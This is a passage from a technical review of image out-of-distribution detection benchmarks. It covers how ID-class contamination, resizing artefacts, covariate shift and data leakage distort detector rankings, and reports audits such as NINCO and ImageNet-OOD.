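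$$\text{strong: } 0.595 \times 0.95 + 0.405 \times 0.20 = 0.646$$

$$\text{weak: } 0.595 \times 0.60 + 0.405 \times 0.30 = 0.479$$

The benchmark therefore puts the weak detector ahead by almost 17 points.

More generally, let the strong detector accept $\Delta a$ more of the ID content and $\Delta f$ less of the true outliers. The order reverses when

$$p\,\Delta a > (1-p)\,\Delta f$$

On Places, the order of the two detectors reverses once $\Delta a$ exceeds about 0.7 times $\Delta f$. The factor is 1.4 on SSB-hard and about 19 on OpenImage-O, which makes a reversal very unlikely on OpenImage-O. If both detectors accept the same share of ID content, their order stays correct, but the gap between them shrinks by the factor $1-p$. On Places, a true difference of 10 points is then measured as 4 points.

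AUROC splits in the same way. It compares random ID test images with random images from the outlier dataset, and a share $p$ of those comparisons involves ID content on both sides. If the detector scores the contaminating images just like ordinary ID images, it wins half of these comparisons. A perfect detector wins all the others, so its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{max}} = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)$$

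The ceiling is 0.70 for Places, 0.79 for SSB-hard, 0.87 for Textures and 0.98 for OpenImage-O.

These ceilings hold only if contaminating images score like ordinary ID images. In practice, the ID object may be small, partly hidden or at the edge of the picture, so the detector may give the image a lower score. A detector can exceed the ceiling this way, but only by rating images with ID content as more likely to be outliers than the ID test images.

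Something like this seems to happen on SSB-hard. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the ID content would have a measured FPR@95 of $0.95 \times 0.416$, or 39.5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues got 33.1% with their EVA02-L classifier and the best of 21 detectors. That detector accepted at most about 80% of the ID content, even if it accepted no true outliers. Further progress on SSB-hard could therefore come from flagging more images that belong to ImageNet-1K's classes.

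Contamination may also explain part of the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K. It makes a dataset look harder than it is, and Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet-1K outlier datasets in OpenOOD v1.5 by how hard they looked. The average ceiling is about 0.90 for the near group, counting NINCO as clean, and 0.95 for the far group. MSP's AUROC differs by 9 points between the groups, but we can't tell from these ceilings how much of that gap would disappear after cleaning.

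### What changed after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues scored two detectors on the sampled images, then removed the images with in-distribution content and scored the detectors again. Both detectors used the same ViT.

| Dataset | ID share | FPR@95 for MSP, before and after | FPR@95 for Mahalanobis, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 59.5% → 39.9% | 58.3% → 32.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 66.2% → 40.7% | 49.5% → 16.3% |
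| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 35.2% → 36.1% | 10.2% → 10.1% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 15.2% → 14.1% | 2.0% → 0.5% |

On Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector supposedly got wrong contained ID objects. The scores hardly changed on the two datasets with little contamination.

The Mahalanobis distance was ahead of MSP on Places and Species both before and after cleaning, but its lead on Places grew from 1.2 points to 7.9. The exact size of the lead after cleaning is uncertain because the cleaned Places sample has only about 150 images, which gives each score a standard error of around 4 points.

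Solving the formula for $a$ with these results gives a rough check on the hypothetical example. It suggests that on Places, MSP accepted about 73% of the ID content and the Mahalanobis distance about 76%. On Species, the figures are about 85% and 75%. So the better detector did not always accept more ID content, and the two were much closer than the 95% and 60% in the example. Large reversals are possible but probably not typical for detectors that share a classifier. Comparisons between classifiers may be more vulnerable, since the classifier largely determines whether a detector picks up ID content such as the pole by the road.

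### A dataset without ImageNet objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from other datasets and websites.

ImageNet-1K's classes often have several names, and a class was chosen as an outlier only if it fit none of them. For instance, one ImageNet-1K class is called both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name covers only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan is still an orangutan, so it can't be an outlier. The northern elephant seal qualifies despite the "sea lion" class, because it isn't a sea lion by the biological definition.

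The authors then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. To remind themselves of the 1,000 classes, they displayed the five that a ViT ranked as most likely for each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs that show only an animal's tracks. However, people may be more likely to overlook an ID object if its class is not among the five displayed.

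NINCO keeps its classes separate, so researchers can see where a detector fails. The best combination, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, had a mean FPR@95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they mistake for bagels. It accepted none of the images of several plants. A ViT trained on the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so they can be distinguished from sea lions.

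Detectors also rank differently on NINCO than on the older datasets. With this ViT, the best detector on the older datasets was ViM, which adds a logit for features that point in directions unusual for the training data. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was best and ViM came third. This difference cannot all be attributed to contamination, because NINCO also contains different outliers. On the cleaned samples of the older datasets, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance tied at 22.4%.

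### Blank images

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should flag. They include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, and several kinds of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failures separately from the main score so that averaging doesn't hide them.

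Many feature-based detectors do well on NINCO's photographs but fail these tests. The table shows the share of images accepted for two classifiers, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Classifier and detector | NINCO | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
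| ConvNeXt, MSP | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

ViM beats MSP on NINCO with both classifiers, but accepts every white image. The Mahalanobis distance passes with the ViT and fails with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The Mahalanobis detector accepts a black image when the image's features lie about as close to a class average as those of an ordinary photograph.

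ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a relative version of it each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. A detector based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages did so on only seven. These failures matter in practice because a covered or broken camera can produce a blank image.

### What researchers did with the audit

After the audit, Zhang and colleagues published OpenOOD v1.5, which includes NINCO. For the CIFAR suites, they removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet-1K, however, they kept SSB-hard and Textures. Their version of SSB-hard has 980 categories, while the original has about 1,000. Even if the missing categories contained only ID images, the ID share would still be about 40%.

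Many later papers still treat the contaminated datasets as clean. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses all 5,640 Textures images and describes them as disjoint from the ID classes. It also uses a version of Places from which earlier researchers tried to remove overlapping classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes ImageNet-O as semantically distinct from the 1,000 classes, although the audit found a fifth of it was ID.

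Some papers include NINCO because it is clean but still use the older datasets alongside it. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes NINCO as a fix for known contamination and SSB-hard as having "semantically similar but disjoint classes". *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) calls NINCO noise-free and also tests on SSB-hard and Textures.

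Using a contaminated dataset doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusion wrong. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that compares the largest logit with the average of the others. The score was tested on ImageNet-O and on two cleaner sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose makers inspected every image. With the vision-language model CLIP, it lowered FPR@95 compared with the equivalent of MSP by 3.5 points on ImageNet-O, 2.8 on NINCO and 4.6 on ImageNet-OOD, so the improvement doesn't depend on the contaminated images.

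Similar problems occur in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that the outlier datasets in an earlier benchmark contained objects from the ID categories, some labelled and some not. It argues that all such images must be removed.

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) accept the audit's findings but see limits in the cleaner datasets. NINCO is small, and ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images, but takes them from ImageNet-21K, which many classifiers were pretrained on. The ICONIC-444 dataset contains 3.1 million images of 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, beans and grains.

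Krumpl and colleagues collected their images with an industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a plain blue background, and software crops the images. The operators ran only one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so they knew the class from the source of the material and did not have to judge it by eye. Krumpl and colleagues also removed images of dust and of objects that touched each other.

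This procedure makes stray objects unlikely, though it also produces a much narrower range of images. A good result on almonds and gravel against a blue background is useful for food sorting, but it can't replace a test of an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs.

### Is contamination a matter of convention?

Under the audit's definition, an image is an outlier only if it contains no object from any ID class. Zhang and colleagues instead define an outlier as an image whose correct label is not among the ID labels. If "sky" is the correct label for a photograph with an airplane in it, the photograph is an outlier by their definition but ID by the audit's. A defender of the older datasets could therefore argue that incidental contamination is not an error.

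This reply doesn't apply to categorical contamination, since a rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet by either definition. The audit's percentages combine both kinds of contamination, but we can roughly estimate the share of each in Textures. If its 47 classes are equally large, the four that overlap with ImageNet-1K make up 8.5% of the images, or about a third of the 25.6% that the audit found. Whether the other two thirds are outliers would mostly depend on the definition used.

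Going by a single label also means that the same image could count as either ID or an outlier. The photograph of the sky could have entered ImageNet under "airplane", which would have made it an ID image. A detector receives only the pixels, so it can't be right in both cases.

But looking for objects has problems too, because what counts as an anomaly depends on the task, as Ahmed and Courville argued about the bed in the kitchen. The photograph of the flying fox counts as ID because it contains oranges. A system that sorts fruit might reasonably accept it, but one that monitors wildlife should flag the unfamiliar animal.

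Careful people can also disagree about whether an image contains an ID object. Rozumnyi and colleagues found one in 197 of the 474 validation images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class. But those images were unusually difficult. In the audit's random samples, at most 6.7% of the images from any dataset were unclear, far too few to explain an ID share of 40% or 60%.

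The dispute largely doesn't apply to NINCO, because its images are meant to be outliers by both definitions. Their labels are not ImageNet-1K classes, and no ID object should be visible. But the second requirement also excludes scenes in which an ID object appears next to an unfamiliar one, which a deployed system is likely to encounter.

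## Do detectors respond to new content or to a change in appearance?

An outlier dataset can be free of ID content and still give a misleading score, because images from another source usually differ from the ID data in resolution, framing and style as well as in what they show. This is true of the house numbers used against CIFAR-10. Which of these differences the detector responded to can't be determined from a high AUROC alone.

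New content and a change in appearance first affect a network's activations at different depths. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han trained a classifier on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activation at four depths. Images from the other six classes, which come from the same source, produced nearly the same early activations as ID images and differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers already differed in the early layers, which respond mostly to edges and textures.

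### Artefacts from resizing

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so larger photographs have to be shrunk or cropped before they can serve as outliers. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* shrank and cropped images of scenes from LSUN and objects from Tiny ImageNet, and the four resulting datasets became common tests. The shrunken images contain noise from a faulty resizing step, and the cropped ones originally had a black frame two pixels wide. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) corrected the frame in its own versions.

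*CSI* (2020) shows that the shrunken images can be detected without a neural network. It measures how rough an image is by its total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares this with the average for $M$ training images $x_m$:

$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\,\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

A high score means that the image is unusually rough or unusually smooth. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the results were:

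| Outlier dataset | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.9% |
| ImageNet, corrected resizing | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |
| LSUN, corrected resizing | 44.1% |

The corrected datasets also contain different photographs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) isolates it by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour, copies single pixels and skips the ones in between, which creates jagged edges. A detector based on Gram matrices, which record how features in a layer vary together, accepted only 1.8% of the images resized this way as CIFAR-10. With bicubic resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, it accepted 49.0% and went from the best of four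 detectors to the worst.

The resizing method can also change the ranking of more familiar detectors. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the energy score had a lower FPR@95 than MSP on images resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation (52.4% against 69.0%), but a higher one on images resized with bilinear interpolation (84.9% against 80.0%).

Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets from OpenOOD v1.5 because their artefacts make detection trivial. But removing faulty files isn't enough, because a measure of smoothness also separates most of the house-number images from CIFAR-10, and those images aren't faulty.

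### Outliers from ImageNet's own source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to keep appearance as constant as possible. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K. They chose the classes in four steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 ID classes and all broader and narrower terms in WordNet.
2. They removed everything under "organism", where WordNet's links are unreliable. "Herbivore", for instance, is not linked to the ID class for cattle, although its images show cattle.
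3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. If the only ID classes were dogs and vehicles, the classifier might simply have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat would be another animal.
4. They spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes by sight, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. They then spent six hours removing mislabelled images.

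This left 31,807 images in 637 classes, ranging from fried eggs to capacitors. Because of the second step, the dataset can't test whether a detector notices an unknown animal, although ImageNet-1K has many animal classes. The final check took six hours, which is less than a second per image for one reviewer, so some ID content may remain.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC. The ID images in the first two columns of results are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. Those in the last column come from ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes.

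| Detector | OpenImage-O as outliers | ImageNet-OOD as outliers | ImageNet-OOD as outliers, ImageNet-R as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
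| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B, which discards most of a late layer's activations, beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly worse than MSP, and no detector beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more such images.

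Every detector scores below 50% in the last column, so a drawing of a known object is more likely to get an outlying score than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP comes closest to chance, and most of the newer detectors do much worse.

The low scores for ReAct, which caps unusually large features, call for some caution because Yang and colleagues took each detector's settings from its original paper and used them on all 13 networks. When Zhang and colleagues tuned ReAct for one network, ResNet-50, ReAct beat MSP on both their near and far groups, though those datasets don't hold appearance constant.

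### Is it really the style?

Drawings might be further from ImageNet than new objects are, in which case a detector should react to them more strongly. To control for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by this distance, computed each subset's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a straight line to the results for each dataset.

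At similar distances, the energy, ViM and ReAct scores all detected the ImageNet-R images more easily than the ImageNet-OOD images. For energy, the line's intercept, which is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, had a 95% confidence interval of 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for MSP overlapped. The intercepts describe the gap at other distances only if the two lines have similar slopes. The result also depends on the distances computed with the separate network.

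Yang and colleagues also tested a zoomed-in version of one ostrich photograph. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the image as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD. But the share of ImageNet-OOD that it outranked fell from above 99% to 84% with energy, and to about 61% with ViM and ReAct. This is only one image, but it shows that a detector's score can change a lot while the classifier's prediction stays the same.

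A third test used networks with random, untrained weights. Detectors applied to these networks scored blurred images as outliers and noisy images as more familiar than clean ones, but performed near chance on ImageNet-OOD. Because the networks had learned nothing from data, some of the sensitivity to appearance must come from their structure and the scoring function. The test can't show how much of that sensitivity remains after training.

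### A second comparison, and later detectors

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with other datasets. Part of their aim was to connect OOD detection with open-set recognition, a closely related field whose test outliers are usually held-out classes of the same dataset. To test semantic shift on its own, they used SSB's ImageNet classes and a bird dataset divided into known and unknown species. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-R; ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to photographs; and Waterbirds, which pastes known birds onto new backgrounds.

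All the shifted images counted as outliers here, even those with familiar content. With a ResNet-50, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 75.5% to 77.9% on covariate shift, but only from 80.68% to 80.74% on semantic shift. In-distribution images among SSB's outliers could hide part of a real improvement, but AUROC barely improved on the unknown birds either.

Both studies tested older detectors, mainly on convolutional networks, so they don't rule out better detectors than MSP for new content. For example, the 2025 score by Liang, Hou and colleagues had a lower FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD than the CLIP equivalent of MSP.

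*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that checks an object's parts and whether they fit together, an approach that should depend less on style. It reports strong results even when all the ID images have a covariate shift and the outliers have only a semantic shift. The full method processes about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP detector. A faster variant processes 85 but gives somewhat weaker results.

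### Full-spectrum tests

A standard benchmark measures only whether the detector separates outliers from ordinary ID images. Full-spectrum detection adds ID images with a covariate shift, which the detector must still accept. For example, if dogs are an ID class, flagging a blurred image of a dog is a false alarm.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues combined 45,000 ordinary photographs with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (a later collection of about 10,000 photographs of the same classes), and 10,000 images sampled from ImageNet-C. The outliers were the same as in the standard test, so any change in AUROC comes from the added ID images.

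| Detector | Near-OOD, standard → full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard → full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% → 60.8% | 85.2% → 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% → 62.7% | 90.3% → 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% → 61.2% | 90.9% → 83.0% |

GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. Both lost less than MSP, so the advantage MSP showed under changes of style in the ImageNet-OOD experiments doesn't hold against every newer detector. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort classes into broad groups first, had the smallest drop on the near group, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

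The full-spectrum averages hide how badly detectors do on the added images, because almost half of the ID images are still ordinary photographs. AUROC is an average over ID images, so we can solve for MSP's score $a$ on the shifted ones:

$$\frac{45}{95}\times 76.0 + \frac{50}{95}\times a = 60.8$$

This gives $a \approx 47\%$, slightly below chance and close to the 48% that MSP scored with ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers.

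Training on altered images helps somewhat. AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each training photograph, raised SHE's near-OOD score from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result Zhang and colleagues found. It made almost no difference on the far-OOD datasets.

### Should a detector flag the blurred dog?

Researchers disagree about whether inputs with covariate shift should count as ID. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the usual rule and treats them as ID. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) assigns covariate shift to a separate task, anomaly detection. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable, so a detector should catch it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its detector on both covariate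 and semantic shift.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting shifted images. A person asked to sort dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something new. And if the detector flagged blurred images, a system that refused to classify flagged images would waste the classifier's ability to handle blur.

Their own results limit the second argument. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary photographs and 54.4% on the full-spectrum ID set. By the same calculation as before, it labelled only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. A detector that accepted all of them, as the full-spectrum test requires, would let through almost two wrong labels for every right one. There is therefore a strong case for flagging covariate shift when a wrong label could do serious harm, as when a car's classifier was trained on daytime traffic and is used at night.

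But flagging every shifted image would also discard the 35% that the classifier got right, and existing detectors reject many of those. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured the share of correctly classified images it also rejected. MSP rejected 18% of the correctly classified images from ordinary ImageNet, 42% from ImageNet-R and 54% from ImageNet-C. Energy rejected 19%, 61% and 67%.

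An alternative is failure detection, which flags whatever the classifier gets wrong, whether the cause is a new class, a change in style or an ordinary mistake. MSP was better at this than the other eight detectors on every dataset Yang and colleagues tried. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, MSP had a failure detection AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit, although the maximum logit was slightly better at finding new classes.

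The maximum logit's advantage comes from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. It separates outliers from these images with a score of 61.8%, compared with 54.7% for MSP. When the ID images are correctly classified, MSP does slightly better, at 86.9% compared with 86.3%. The maximum logit is more likely to accept photographs of known objects that the classifier has mislabelled. This improves its score for detecting new classes, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to catch the classifier's errors.

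Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that also depends on the classifier's answers. It counts an image as a success if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector flags an outlier that the classifier gets wrong. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scored only slightly higher (0.661) than the maximum logit (0.658) and energy (0.655).

Failure detection doesn't suit every user either, since an operator may want to know that a camera lens is dirty before the model starts mislabeling images. The remedy may also depend on the kind of shift. Noise might call for cleaning up the image, while a new class might require new training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that risks and remedies differ even between types of covariate shift, and treats each type of corruption as a separate family.

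The ranking of energy and MSP depends on which images count as outliers. Energy scored 6.5 points higher than MSP when Wang and colleagues counted ImageNet-R images as outliers, but 9.1 points lower when Yang and colleagues counted them as in-distribution and used new classes as the outliers. The networks differed, but the ranking reversed mainly because the first test rewards a detector for flagging drawings and the second penalises it. Benchmark makers therefore need to state which shifts a detector must flag, and whether it should accept a shifted image that the classifier still labels correctly.

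## What happens when the detector was fitted or tuned on data like the test outliers?

Even outliers that contain no ID objects and match the ID data in style can give a misleading score if data like them went into building the detector. This is called leakage, and it can happen in four ways:

- The data used to fit the detector includes the outlier class.
- Researchers tune or fit the detector on outliers from the test dataset.
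- They train the classifier on outliers that resemble the test outliers.
- The network learned the outlier class in pretraining, before anyone built a detector on it.

Including the outlier class in the fitting data makes a detector look worse than it is, while tuning or training on outliers like those in the test set usually makes it look better. The evidence on pretraining is mixed.

### A familiar class labelled as an outlier

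In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) audited a detector on the Tobacco benchmark, a collection of documents sorted by type. The detector switches off random parts of a network 25 times, measures how the network's representation of the document changes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from these measurements. With memos as the outliers, it had an AUROC of 0.326, so it rated memos as more familiar than ID documents in about two thirds of comparisons. On the network's ordinary features, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.634.

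The memos looked familiar because the network had learned memos as one of its classes, and the data used to fit the detector also included them.

This detector fits a single average and covariance matrix to all the ID data. If that data includes memos, the covariance matrix includes the ways memos differ from other documents, so these differences add little to the distance. The test then compares one familiar class with a mixture of familiar classes, which should give an AUROC around 0.5. The AUROC falls below 0.5 if the class lies closer to the overall average than most ID documents do, as memos apparently did.

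Balachandran later created 20 leaks on purpose and recorded the better of two detectors' scores for each. These scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 and averaged 0.51, which is about chance. Only some leaked classes scored far below chance.

Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.936. Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, and the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The extreme inversion did not return in any of the 35 retrained models for documents and newsgroup posts.

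This case shows that the mistake is easy to make, but not that it is common. The paper that introduced the underlying method had correctly kept its outlier class out of training. The poor result on memos came from an earlier audit by Balachandran.

### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran based a test for leaks on a contradiction in the memo results. A linear classifier trained with labels to separate memos from the other documents had an AUROC of 1.000, while the detectors, which had no such labels, did badly. The test flags a suspected leak if the classifier scores at least 0.95 and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors scores below 0.65. The idea is that a network makes the classes it was trained on easy to separate, whereas a new class that detectors find hard is usually harder to separate even with labels.

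He checked the test on four networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| Outlier class | Settings | AUROC of the better detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the fitting data | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| Same class, removed from the fitting data | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| From another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

The test therefore caught 18 of 20 leaks (95% confidence interval 70–97%) and correctly passed 31 of 32 clean settings (84–99%). The 52 settings are not independent, because they share only four networks. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, which lie far enough from the other classes to look unusual even when the fitting data includes them. The false alarm came from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The detectors do badly on this pair because CIFAR-100's narrower classes overlap heavily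 with CIFAR-10's broad ones.

The supervised classifier scored at least 0.94 in every setting, and the 0.65 cutoff alone would have produced the same decisions. The classifier did help in a later check on text, where the best detector scored only 0.57 on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. The supervised classifier scored 0.91, so the test correctly passed this hard but clean class.

Refitting the detector without the suspect class gives stronger evidence. The network and test images stay the same, so a large jump in AUROC points to the fitting data as the cause. When Balachandran used the networks' ordinary features, this comparison separated leaked from clean classes in all 20 pairs. But with measurements taken by switching off parts of a network, the test wrongly flagged three of five classes that had been removed from the fitting data. It also detected the original memo leak in only two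 of five runs on ordinary features, so a pass does not rule out a leak.

Balachandran also ran the test on 24 standard pairings of a trained network and an outlier dataset. It flagged only one, the same CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and that was a false alarm. This kind of leak was already unlikely because standard benchmarks take their outliers from other datasets and fit detectors only on the ID training set. The audit shows that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the test would catch.

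The test also doesn't detect when an outlier dataset contains in-distribution classes. STL-10, one of the outlier datasets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, yet it passed the test on both CIFAR-10 networks.

### Scores below chance without a leak

A detector can score below chance even when the outlier class is missing from its fitting data. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of three datasets in turn and fitted three simple detectors to the rest. Some held-out classes scored as more typical than the classes used for fitting.

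They link this to how much the classes overlap, which they measure with "neighbourhood class leakage". For each image, they find a fixed number of nearest neighbours and calculate the share from a different class. "Leakage" here does not mean that test data entered the fit.

The index for a dataset is the average of these shares over its images. It is near 0 if each class forms its own cluster and about 0.9 if ten equally common classes are mixed at random. Computed on raw pixels, the index was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. AUROC was below 0.5 in 3% of the tests on Fashion-MNIST and 43% of those on CIFAR-10.

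The index is only a rough guide. When Ascárate and colleagues replaced Fashion-MNIST's pixels with features from a generative model, the index fell slightly to 0.23, but the share of scores below chance rose to 23%. The experiments used either pixels or features learned without class labels, so these rates may not apply to detectors built on a trained classifier.

Reversing the score would improve results for the classes that scored below chance but make them worse for those that scored above it. An operator doesn't know which kind of outlier will arrive, so can't choose the direction in advance. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the overlap between classes before treating such a benchmark as evidence of general detection ability.

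Balachandran applied the overlap index to the same 52 settings. Its AUROC for separating leaked from clean settings was 0.52, compared with 0.995 for Balachandran's own test. The leaked classes formed separate clusters, so most of their neighbours had the same label and the index stayed low. All 20 leaks were of the kind Balachandran's test was designed to find, so the result doesn't show that the index is worse in general. Someone investigating a score below chance should check both the fitting data and the overlap between classes.

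### Learning to recognise the test dataset

Some detectors use outliers to choose a setting or to fit a rule that combines several measurements. Researchers usually test such a rule on different images from the same outlier dataset. This shows that the rule hasn't memorised individual images, but the rule may still have learned to recognise the dataset.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the improvement comes from this. They split each outlier dataset in half and tested on the second half. In one condition, they fitted the rule on the first half of the same dataset. In the other, they fitted it on the first halves of all the other outlier datasets. The ID images and the test images were the same in both. They call the average difference in AUROC the inflation:

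$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}}(t) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{others}}(t)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of outlier datasets, five for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. Where two figures appear, the first is for fitting on the test dataset and the second is for fitting only on the other datasets in $T$.

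| What the outliers were used for | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 80.84% |
| Choosing one constant | 89.91% → 89.39% | 82.28% → 80.75% |
| Linear rule on 13 summary scores | 92.09% → 90.15% | 85.23% → 80.42% |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.91% → 91.65% | 94.51% → 74.70% |

The score in the first row needs no outliers. It compares an image's distance to the nearest ID class with how much its distances to all the classes vary. On ImageNet-1K, fitting a linear rule on all features appears to improve on this score by 9.78 points, but the gain falls to 2.52 points when the test dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, holding out the test dataset turns an apparent gain of 13.67 points into a loss of 6.14.

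The effect is even larger at a fixed threshold. For the linear rule on all features, FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K was 5.0% when the fit included the test dataset and 35.3% when it didn't. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

ID contamination is a separate reason to distrust the 98.91%. If images with ID content score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector would average only about 93% on these five datasets. The rule can exceed that only by also treating many images of ImageNet-1K classes as outliers.

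### Why the gain disappears

Ordinary overfitting from too many adjustable parameters seems to explain little of the inflation. When Lee and Kang fed the same 13 summary scores to networks of different sizes, going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised the inflation by only 1.6 points.

The rule's ability to tell which ID class an image was close to mattered more. If the outliers are plants, which tend to lie near ImageNet's flower classes, a rule could learn that anything near those classes is an outlier. It would then do well on other photographs from the plant dataset, but what it learned wouldn't help it detect textures.

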